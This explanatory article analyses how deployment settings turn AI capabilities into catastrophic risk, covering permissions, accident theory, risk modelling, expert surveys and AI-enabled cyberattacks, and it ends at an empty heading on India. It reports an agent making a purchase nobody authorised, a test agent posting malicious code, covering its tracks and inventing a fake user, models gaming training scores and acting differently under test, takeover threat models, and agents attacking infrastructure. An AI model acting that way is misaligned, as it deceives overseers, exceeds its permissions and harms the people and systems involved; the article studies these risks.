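# How catastrophic AI risks arise from deployment into cybersecurity, biology, information and decision systems

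## What deployment adds to a model's capabilities

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will contribute to harm on the scale of a severe pandemic, a major war or the collapse of a continent's power supply. Much of the research on this risk starts with what a model, the trained program at the core of an AI product, can do. A model can cause harm only when a person acts on its output or software carries out its commands, so the same model can be nearly harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

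A city finance office that handles a few thousand invoices a month might use a language model to draft a short note on each one, covering who is requesting payment, how much, and whether the amount matches the original order. A clerk reads the note and then pays or refuses. The office could instead connect the same model to its bank and let it issue payments without approval. If the model occasionally overlooks a decimal point and reads 1,250.00 as 125,000, it will do so equally often in both arrangements, and a test of its reading would give the same score. But the clerk will usually notice an absurd figure and stop the payment, whereas with the bank connection, the money is gone by the time anyone looks.

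Overpaying for printer paper does little harm, but the case is simple enough to follow from start to finish, and the larger dangers in cybersecurity, biology, war and finance have the same parts.

### The basic terms

A capability is what a model can do when tested, regardless of the setting in which people later use it. Definitions differ on how favourable the test conditions should be. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which had advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, define it as what a system can do "in specific conditions". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, mean ideal conditions, in which testers have drawn out the system's best performance and supplied every resource it needs. They use "propensity" for what a system tends to do in everyday use. A model might be able to read every invoice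 correctly under ideal conditions but still occasionally miss a decimal point in everyday office work.

An AI system is a model plus the software around it, such as a chat window, a filter or a bank connection. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, usually with little supervision. The arrangement that issues payments is a simple agent, unlike the one that drafts notes.

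Deployment means putting a model to use. Its users may be members of the public, business customers or employees of the company that built it, so a model can be deployed before it is released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that develops it, and describes arrangements that outside customers don't get. An internal system may read the company's private code, write to its experimental code and start training further models. Companies also often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used inside their developers' companies before anywhere else.

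The developer is the organisation that builds a model, and the deployer is the one that puts it to use. In the example, an AI company is the developer and the city is the deployer. In internal deployment, one company is both. The law gives developers and deployers different duties, and they can also differ in competence. A well-made model does not make up for a careless deployer. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) contrasts a multinational that has lawyers and audit procedures with a small hiring platform that buys an AI tool off the shelf and has little capacity to oversee it. The European Union's AI Act puts both companies in the same risk class.

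There is no agreed threshold for how much harm counts as a catastrophe. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most capable models, sets a low one. As the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) summarises it, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Legislators lowered the number of people from 100 in an earlier draft, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

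Researchers mostly set a higher threshold for catastrophe than the Californian definition does. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, considers events that cause several million deaths or severely disrupt the global social and political order. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They warn that evidence of severe disruption is not evidence of any of these. From here on, catastrophe means roughly a million deaths, $100 billion of damage, or the collapse of infrastructure or institutions on a continental scale. Many events that meet the Californian definition would not meet this one, so people who disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is may be thinking of different events.

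### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues wanted a way to reduce the risk of losing control of AI systems without waiting for researchers to settle which capabilities create it. Nobody has agreed on a list of those capabilities, let alone on the level at which each becomes dangerous. What a system has access to is much easier to establish. So Stix and colleagues divide a system's setting into deployment context, affordances and permissions. They devised the scheme for loss of control, but it fits a fraudster's use of a model just as well. (Whether the setting or the capability matters more is a separate dispute.)

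A model's deployment context is its task together with its environment, and both affect the risk. An army that uses a model to transcribe archive documents runs a different risk from one that uses it in a targeting system, although both environments are military. In the finance office, summarising closed accounts from the 1990s and settling live invoices are different contexts, even if the same staff do both. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction there would do severe damage and if the surroundings are so complex, or leave so little time to react, that one failure easily sets off others. Their candidates are critical national infrastructure (services such as power and water that a population depends on), the military, and AI research itself. Malfunctions do more damage in these contexts, though they are no more likely there than elsewhere.

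An affordance is a resource or channel through which a system can affect the world, such as internet access, an email account or a link to a bank. A model that only drafts notes for a clerk has one affordance, the clerk's screen. It may be able to fill in a transfer form, but it can't submit one without a link to the bank.

A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance without asking anyone first. The city could install the bank link but withhold permission, so that the model prepares each transfer and an official releases it. It could also let the model make payments of up to 500 dollars without asking and require a signature for larger ones. Conversely, permission to pay bills has no effect until somebody connects the model to the bank. Stix and colleagues make the same point with social media, where a system may have access to read posts but lack permission to publish any.

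Permission can mean either that someone has authorized an action or that the software allows it. In one real case, a user asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, only to find the cheapest option for a purchase, but Operator bought it. OpenAI had trained the agent to ask for consent before irreversible steps, including purchases. Operator had the affordance, a way to pay, and although no one had authorized the purchase, nothing in the software stopped it. A permission that exists only as an instruction or a trained habit is weaker than a limit enforced by the bank's computers. A finance office that tells a model not to pay more than 500 dollars is therefore less protected than one whose bank blocks the model's larger payments.

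The distinction between capability and affordance holds for most purposes, but the line is not always clear. A model does better arithmetic with a calculator than without one, so its test results depend partly on which tools the testers allow. A test without tools can therefore understate what the model will be able to do once a deployer provides them.

### Misuse, accident and structure

Context, affordances and permissions describe a system before anything has gone wrong. An older set of terms classifies harm by its cause, and for years it had two categories, misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm from people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean to do damage. A supplier who forges invoices to trick the payment model is misusing it. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in ways nobody intended, such as the lost decimal point.

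Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that dividing risks into misuse and accidents leaves out a great deal, because both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the machine that failed. They added a third category, structure, which covers how a technology changes the incentives and options of everyone around it. Their example from outside AI is the European railway network of 1914. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise fully or not at all. On one prominent but still contested reading, this helped bring about a war that many of those governments considered defensive.

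In a structural version of the payment case, neighbouring cities might start to pay suppliers within the hour. Suppliers would then expect this speed and charge slow payers more, and one finance office after another would drop its clerk. No single office could change much by keeping its clerk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

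In practice the three overlap. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount the case of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Later investigation found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. These pressures were a structural cause of the accident, which early commentary had blamed on the car's vision system alone, and better engineers might not have been enough to prevent it.

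Bengio and colleagues now sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which is nearly the same division under new names. They use "systemic risk" to mean a risk that arises from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations or society, rather than directly from a model's capabilities. In the EU's AI Act the term means almost the opposite, a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.

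### Tight coupling and common-mode failure

Some settings turn small failures into large ones. The standard account of how this happens comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators could easily have handled any one of the four failures there, but the failures interacted in ways nobody had foreseen. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators followed their training and made matters worse.

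Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* traces "normal" accidents to two properties of a system, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in unexpected ways. In a tightly coupled system, the process allows no delay, its steps have a fixed order, there is little slack, and one part's failure reaches the next before anyone can step in. A dam is simple but tightly coupled, because nobody can isolate a failed component from the rest. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since somebody can always stand in for an absent lecturer. Perrow calls these accidents normal because he held that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious one, however hard people try to prevent it.

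Payments are loosely coupled when the bank collects transfers and sends them overnight, which gives the office until evening to notice two extra zeros in an amount. When transfers are instant and final, payments are tightly coupled and the office has no time to catch the error.

Common-mode failure is the simultaneous failure of many parts that share one cause or component. Keeping a spare, the usual remedy, doesn't help because the spare fails too. Gil's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi* describes how a single tsunami in 2011 flooded the nuclear plant's emergency diesel generators and some of the batteries that should have taken over from them. Similarly, if a city uses a second copy of the same model to check the first for misread invoices, both copies may well overlook the same decimal point, and so may the copies in every other city that uses the model.

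Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) object to Perrow's pessimism in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They accept that complexity and tight coupling raise the danger, and that spare parts and added safety devices can backfire. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and led to a partial meltdown. But they think Perrow considered only that kind of remedy. Designers can also remove a hazard altogether, or loosen the coupling on purpose, as air traffic control does by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far apart. Perrow also recommends decoupling in his own entry, so they seem to disagree mainly about how often anyone will accept the loss of speed and efficiency. He also concedes that the world turned out to be less tightly coupled than many had feared.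 When the year 2000 arrived, many computers failed over the date, but the failures didn't spread.

### From capability to harm

The deadliest case in Perrow's entry is the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. Hundreds of chemical plants with similar potential had operated for decades, but Bhopal is the only disaster of its size. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad. They were not, because each lacked at least one of the conditions that must coincide for such a disaster: a large volume of poison, the wrong wind, people living close by in flimsy houses with no warning, and a weak emergency response.

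Harm from AI also has to pass through several conditions, and they form a rough chain. In the payment case it looks like this:

1. A capability. The model can read invoices and fill in transfers.
2. Someone or something that uses it. This may be the city, a fraudster with forged invoices, or an agent working through the night with nobody at the keyboard.
3. A system it acts on. Here that is the city's bank account and, behind it, the suppliers and services that live on the city's money.
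4. Defences that hold or fail, such as the clerk, the payment limit and the bank's fraud checks.
5. Spread. One wrong payment remains one wrong payment, or a thousand cities with the same model make it in the same hour.
6. Response. Somebody notices, halts the payments, recovers what is recoverable and keeps the suppliers going in the meantime.

Other authors divide the chain differently. Chin uses three stages, hazard, event and consequence, and often treats the model's capability as the hazard, since people can use the same ability for good or bad ends. Sienicki and Sienicki extend the chain past the catastrophe to whether humanity recovers. They insist that every step needs its own argument, because evidence for one step does not support the whole sequence. A model's high test score, for example, establishes only the first step.

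The order can vary. A bank may freeze an account before an error has spread, so response comes before spread. Structural pressure can act at several points in the list at once. For example, cities competing to pay faster can remove the clerk, raise the payment limit and shorten the time for a response.

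## How capability and setting combine into an estimate of risk

To turn a chain from capability to harm into an estimate of risk, an analyst gives each link a number and multiplies. This example uses invented figures. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to use an AI model against some essential service. One attempt in five (0.2) reaches a target, one in twenty of those (0.05) beats the target's defences, and one in a hundred of those (0.01) spreads far enough to become a disaster:

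1,000 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.1 disasters a year

In other words, 200 attempts reach a target, 10 get through, and a disaster happens about once every ten years. If the operators of the service halve any one of the three fractions, they halve the risk to 0.05 disasters a year, so they may as well pick the one that costs least to halve.

Suppose a more capable model doubles all three fractions. The risk then rises eightfold, to 0.8 disasters a year, because the three increases multiply (2 × 2 × 2 = 8).

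### Trees and networks

The calculation above is a small event tree. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method as starting from one initiating event and branching wherever a safeguard might succeed or fail. Multiplying the initiating event's frequency by the probability of each branch along a path gives the path's expected frequency. A full tree also includes the paths that end short of disaster. Here, 190 attempts a year reach a target and fail, and nearly 10 get in without spreading but may still harm the target.

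A fault tree works the other way, starting with the disaster, or "top event", and tracing back through the combinations of failures that could cause it, joined by AND and OR. In the city finance office, a wrong payment goes out if the model misreads an invoice AND the clerk misses the error. The clerk misses it if she is away OR too rushed to look. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the model misreads one invoice in 1,000, and that the clerk is away for 4% of invoices and too rushed for another 6%. Then one invoice in 10,000 leads to a wrong payment. The tree also shows which small sets of failures are enough to cause the top event, and therefore where only a single safeguard prevents it.

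The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both methods to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

A Bayesian network is better suited to causes that affect several steps at once. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, each showing that the value of one variable changes the probabilities of another. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. In the disaster example, an analyst could add a variable for the model's capability, with arrows to all three fractions. Evidence about capability, such as a test result, would then shift all three estimates.

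Whether the fractions rise together affects the expected number of disasters, even when nobody knows whether they will rise. Suppose the expected number is now 0.1 a year, and the next model is equally likely to double each of the three fractions or leave it unchanged. If the three outcomes are independent, the expected number becomes 0.1 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 0.34 a year. If either all three fractions double or none does, it becomes the average of 0.8 and 0.1, which is 0.45. The second figure is a third higher, although each fraction has the same chance of doubling in both cases.

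Most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at the others. But estimating the correlations is laborious, because there is one for every pair of parameters. Five parameters have ten pairs, and ten parameters have 45. Sometimes these estimates are so uncertain that including them makes the result worse.

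### Two proposals for AI

Lawmakers increasingly expect developers to assess catastrophic risks but mostly don't specify how. Jackson and colleagues compare two proposed methods, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. Several of the paper's authors had worked on one proposal or the other, and the paper does not conclude that either is better.

Murray and colleagues proposed the scenario-based method in 2025. Analysts choose representative scenarios, each defined by an attacker, a target and a route of attack. For each scenario, they estimate how often attackers try, how likely they are to complete the steps, and how much damage they do. They use historical data to set a baseline without AI, and experts then judge how much a given score on a capability test should change each estimate. The experts give ranges, and a computer samples from them many times to produce a range for expected annual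 damage. A companion study of cyberattacks found that AI raised the risk in every type of attack it modelled. In some types, AI gave attackers new abilities, while in others it mainly let them work faster or let less skilled people take part.

The second proposal, which Jackson and several colleagues published in 2026, uses a Bayesian network. It represents attackers, defenders and protective measures as variables, rather than following individual attacks step by step, and estimates the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a preset threshold. Crossing it could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. Arrows in a standard Bayesian network cannot form a loop, so the method does not easily represent attackers and defenders adapting to each other. The probability tables also grow quickly. A yes-or-no variable that depends on ten other yes-or-no variables needs probabilities for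 1,024 combinations.

The scenario method seems better for deciding which defence to fund first, because it shows where an attack is hardest to complete. The network is better for deciding whether a risk has exceeded a set threshold. Workshop participants expected to need several models at once, as weather forecasters do. Two models might give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank remedies in the same order, which may be all a decision-maker needs.

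### Why the failure data are missing

Neither proposal solves the problem of how to get the numbers. A nuclear reactor has a known set of parts, and engineers can specify most of the ways they might fail. This is harder for a general-purpose AI model, which works in open-ended settings, can make errors that look plausible, and is opaque even to its developers.

No one can check the final estimate against experience, as insurers do when they test models of flood risk against flood records. No AI catastrophe has happened, near misses are poorly documented, and waiting for a disaster to validate the model would defeat its purpose. Even in cybersecurity, which has better records than most fields, databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI played a part. As attackers adopt AI for routine work, it also gets harder to establish a baseline for how well they would have done without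 it.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem starts earlier, because nobody can list all the events that need probabilities. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Past data cover only the first group. The paper proposes that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism when they estimate their losses from a fictional attack on Atlanta as part of a government exercise.

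Scenarios that nobody has imagined still count as zero, which is one reason the workshop participants thought many current estimates may be lower bounds. Adding up separate scenarios can also miss interactions between them. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a future in which disinformation, wider access to weapons, inequality and other harms make one another worse, until the total harm far exceeds what they would cause separately. Bales argues only that this future is plausible enough to investigate. If harms do interact this way, using a separate event tree for each one would underestimate the total risk, even if the fractions in each tree were accurate.

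Uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, can test individual steps in a path to harm. Analysts have to ask experts about most of the other steps.

### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries on this question. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people finished all of them.

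The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons and misaligned AI. For each risk within their expertise, participants spread 100 points across five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Participants did this twice, once assuming that current practices would continue and once assuming that governments and companies would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

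With current practices, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% average probability of catastrophe by 2030. These are the five that the panel rated most severe overall:

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, current practices | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
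| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with the measures in place, and no risk fell below 5%. The measures cut the estimated probability of the top two risks by a little over two-fifths, not far from the effect of halving one fraction in the event tree. So this panel thought the setting matters a good deal, but that ordinary precautions would still leave a large risk. The comparison is rough because the survey described the measures in one sentence, and participants may have pictured quite different policies.

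The 18 figures can't be reliably combined into one, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability and warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. A biological weapon made with AI, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%, but if the same few events lay behind all 18 risks, it could be little more than 21.5%, the figure for the largest risk.

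The individual figures may be too high, for several reasons. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and these participants rated only the risks they specialised in. Earlier research found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they were estimating events that kill at least 800 million people, so part of the gap comes from the difference in definition. The experts disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes, where an average can hide a split between people who see almost no danger and people who see a great deal. The ranking and rough size of the figures are probably more useful than the exact percentages. The panel also finished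 its work before 2026, when some of the assumptions behind forecasts of AI progress changed.

### The dispute over "normal technology"

How far the risk rises with capability depends on whether the fractions in the tree rise together. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that they have to. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) summarises their view that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car and the internet.

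Kapoor and Narayanan's case about AI safety rests only partly on slow adoption, though people often take that to be the whole of it. Narayanan's slides, which share the title *AI as Normal Technology* with the pair's essay and newsletter, separate a new capability from the products built on it, their early users, and the later changes in how people work. Each stage takes time, which limits harms that depend on deployment. For example, a model cannot empty a city's bank account if no city has connected it to one. But an attacker can skip all these stages, as Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in the newsletter in May 2026. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society builds up its defences.

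Critics answer that greater capability weakens those defences. A better model might find more targets, get past more safeguards and spread further, and doubling all three fractions would raise the risk eightfold. The best reply is that defenders can use the model too. If it doubles the share of attempts that reach a target, but defenders use it to halve the other two fractions, the risk falls by half (2 × ½ × ½), so capability alone does not determine whether the risk rises or falls.

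But defenders have to adopt the technology before it can help them, which creates a tension between Kapoor and Narayanan's two arguments. Slow adoption protects jobs from automation, but it can also leave a hospital exposed, because the hospital must buy the tool, test it and train its staff, while a criminal can start using it immediately. Thompson adds that AI can develop abilities that even its developers didn't expect, and nobody can prepare for an ability that nobody has found. Thompson thinks this justifies extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release.

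Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such limits depend on a single chokepoint. Controls on nuclear weapons could rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, whereas rivals can match the best AI models within months. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spread defences across society, and they accept that testing models before release could give defenders a head start. That seems right, but their optimism then depends on defenders using that head start, and they say that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

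### When the danger lies in training

Paul Christiano worries about a risk that doesn't require an attacker. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, reported in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he argued that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the scoring. He cited a test that Britain's AI Security Institute ran earlier that year, in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on a public software site to complete its task. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent covered its tracks and invented another user to vouch for it. A single episode shows that this behaviour occurs, but not how common it is.

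This would change the structure of the tree as well as its numbers. Ordinary defences face many separate attackers, most of whom give up or make mistakes. A system trying to escape control could choose the weakest point in all the defences at once. Christiano thinks it could also recruit human allies and play institutions off against one another (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He also said that models can notice when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. If so, the fractions that analysts estimate from tests may be too low.

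Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with people powerless to stop them. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as putting the chance within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. His estimate for the next year is about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that he sees a one-in-three chance, on the current path, that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. If the two one-year figures rest on the same assumptions, they imply roughly a 30% chance that such a system, if built, would take over within that year. These are one researcher's judgements, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against.

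Christiano argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still acquire abilities that would leave humans very little chance of controlling it. This is his response to the objection that even a very capable system can do little without permissions and access to money, machines or people. Developers also tend to give their internal systems more access than customers' systems get. Still, Christiano's estimate depends partly on the setting. He hopes governments will slow development, which he thinks would lower the risk but leave it "exceptionally high", and he wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft.

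### What 2026 did to forecasts of slow progress

Forecasts of slow AI progress have done badly. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a person. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached 14.5 hours. *AI 157 burn the boats* points out that only a few months earlier the forecaster Ajeya Cotra had predicted 24 hours at the end of the year. The measurement is noisy, but if the length was doubling every three to four months, as the piece suggests, models would have passed 24 hours by about May. Christiano had long expected a relatively gradual and safe transition, but by September he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

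Forecasts of slow economic effects held up better, at least into the spring. In May, Thompson still found average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. Kapoor and Narayanan's thesis never depended on models being weak. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) told readers who had accepted the thesis because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing that they might have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, an impressive release does not refute it. In May 2026, Google claimed that its agents had built an operating system for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues criticised the claim, but accepted that there was growing evidence that agents could work for very long periods with little or no help.

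Faster progress does put more strain on their argument about defence. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every three to four months, it grows eight- to sixteenfold in a year. A hospital that takes a year to replace its software would then face attackers with far more capable models than it had planned for.

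## Cybersecurity: the race between attacking software flaws and repairing them

A hospital's booking program, like any large piece of software, contains mistakes. Most are harmless, but a few would let an outsider read patients' files or shut the program down. Security specialists call the dangerous ones vulnerabilities, or flaws. AI models have become good at finding flaws, and they can help both people who want to repair the program and people who want to break into it. Whether the hospital is harmed depends largely on whether its copy is repaired before an attacker gets to it.

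### From discovery to installation

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the booking program. By custom, she reports it privately to the maintainer, the company or group of volunteers that looks after the program, and says nothing in public until a repair exists. The maintainer confirms the flaw, writes a correction, checks that it breaks nothing else, and releases an update. Each hospital or clinic that runs the program remains vulnerable until it installs the update. The release may even put it in more danger in the meantime, because attackers now know there was something to repair.

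AI has sped up the early steps most. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports examples from Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Horne said the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many of the world's servers use, had repaired more than a thousand flaws in a single month, and large technology companies were fixing hundreds in one update. Because these figures count finished repairs, AI seems to be helping people write fixes as well as find flaws.

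The steps between finding a flaw and repairing it are harder to speed up. A model can write a plausible report in minutes, but a maintainer still has to read it and check whether the flaw is real, and some widely used programs have only a handful of volunteer maintainers.

Most of the delay happens at installation. The hospital's technicians have to check that the updated booking program still exchanges data with the laboratory and the X-ray machines. They also need a night when the wards can do without the program, and a budget for the overtime. If the manufacturer of an old scanner has gone out of business, there will be no update, and the hospital must replace the scanner, isolate it or keep using it with the flaw. A model can help with the tests, but the hospital still has to wait for a quiet night, which may be hard to find in winter.

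Faster discovery of flaws adds to this work. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", The Record reported, meaning a rush of updates as years' worth of hidden flaws come to light in quick succession. For example, a hypothetical hospital that can test and install 40 updates a month would be 20 behind after one month and 240 behind after a year if 60 arrived each month. Counts of flaws overstate the work, because one update can repair hundreds. The NCSC blames much of the exposure on past thrift. In *Cyber chief*, a statement from November 2026, it called the habit "tech on the cheap" and asked for urgent investment.

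### The window of exposure

The window of exposure is the time from when attackers can use a flaw until it is repaired on a given system. A flaw in the booking program therefore has a separate window for each copy of the program, and each window closes when the owner of that copy applies the repair.

Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose 10,000 systems run the program, the update comes out on day 0, and every 30 days the owners fix half of the systems that are still unrepaired. After 30 days 5,000 systems are open, after 60 days 2,500, and after *t* days:

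10,000 × ½^(*t*/30)

An attacker who needs 60 days to learn how to use the flaw finds 2,500 systems open, while one who needs only a day finds about 9,770. The faster attacker has almost four times as many targets, even though the owners behaved identically in both cases.

The same formula shows how much faster repair would help:

| Time in which owners fix half of what is left | Open on day 1 | Open on day 7 | Open on day 60 |
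|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9,770 | 8,510 | 2,500 |
| 10 days | 9,330 | 6,160 | 156 |
| 12 hours | 2,500 | fewer than 1 | 0 |

Tripling the speed of repair nearly eliminates the slow attacker's targets but makes little difference to the fast one. The owners would have to make repairs sixty times faster than at the start to hold the day-1 attacker to 2,500 systems.

This arithmetic makes sense of official advice that would otherwise look unreasonable. In *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* (November 2026), Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre asked companies to install critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours of release.

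Few organisations come close to that. The 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, from the telecoms company Verizon, found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of their critical flaws from a US government list of those already under attack. About 8% were still open after a year. These figures predate the current wave of AI-found flaws and may have changed since. The 8% also reveals a weakness in the worked example. With a steady halving every 30 days, only about two of the 10,000 systems would still be open after a year, whereas 8% would be 800. In practice, many owners fix flaws within weeks while some never do, and an average doesn't show the second group.

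The Swiss NCSC came across that group in its review of the second half of 2025. Criminals were extorting money from Swiss organisations by exploiting a flaw from 2024. The manufacturer had published instructions for correcting it, but the NCSC noted that not everyone affected had followed them consistently.

Attackers have become very fast. *AI in Cybersecurity*, from the security site Neoguard, reports that Mandiant, Google Cloud's threat-intelligence arm, put the average start of exploitation in 2025 at seven days *before* a repair was available. This average can only cover flaws that are known to have been attacked, and a few that attackers used secretly for months could lower it considerably. Still, a negative average means that in many of the cases that mattered, attacks began before there was a repair to install, so even an owner who met the Swiss deadline would have been too late.

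### What attacking agents have done so far

In November 2025 Anthropic published the first detailed account of an attack run mostly by AI, an espionage campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. The model's output also contained fabrications, and sometimes included login details that didn't work. Outsiders could check little of this because Anthropic, which supplied the model, was also the main source of evidence. As the supplier, Anthropic could also close the attackers' accounts.

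By the autumn of 2026 many attackers no longer depended on such a supplier. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the British NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to free attack software, written to test defences, combined with either illegally resold access to commercial models or cheap, capable open models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so there is no account for a supplier to close.

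#### Switzerland

On 24 November 2026 the Swiss NCSC confirmed the country's first attacks by AI agents. In May, its *Use of AI in vulnerability management* (2026) had called the scale of autonomous attacks unclear. *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a broadcast interview in which the agency's director, Florian Schütz, gave the numbers two days after the announcement. The attackers got in in four of the five confirmed cases. Three of the five targets were operators of critical infrastructure, which in Switzerland include suppliers of electricity, drinking water and telecoms, and the attackers breached two of them. There were no major outages, and nobody yet knows who was responsible.

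The agents relied on weak passwords and publicly known flaws. They worked quickly and switched to another known method when a defence stopped them, which left victims less time to react.

Four successes in five attempts is a poor guide to how often such attacks work, because failed attempts are probably missing from the count. An organisation that repels an attack may never notice it, and the smaller companies among the Swiss victims came forward voluntarily. In its first notice, the agency said that every known attack had succeeded, and The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) found no explanation for the change in the count in either the notice or the interview.

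The number of attacks was also small by Swiss standards. The government received 325 reports of attacks on critical infrastructure in 2025, according to Swissinfo's *Almost one attack a day reported on critical Swiss infrastructures*. Three more attacks would have attracted no attention if people had carried them out by hand. The agency is worried about the growing number of attacking agents available to anyone online, which it says has almost doubled since October, although this figure counts programs rather than victims.

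#### Italy

Italy's national incident response team issued its warning about the scale of attacks in the same week. The Hacker News and Italpress' *L'ACN lancia l'allarme* (2026) both reported that, in cases the team had observed itself, agents broke into many systems within a few hours. A human team can also break into many systems, but only as fast as its staff can work, while whoever runs an agent can start more copies.

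In Sky TG24's *Attacchi hacker in Italia, trovate tracce d'azione di agenti AI* (2026), Andrea Quacivi, who directs Italy's cybersecurity agency, warns chief executives and senior officials that "technological debt", meaning old technology they have kept putting off replacing, can be fatal in such attacks. Quacivi says they must deal with it at once.

#### India

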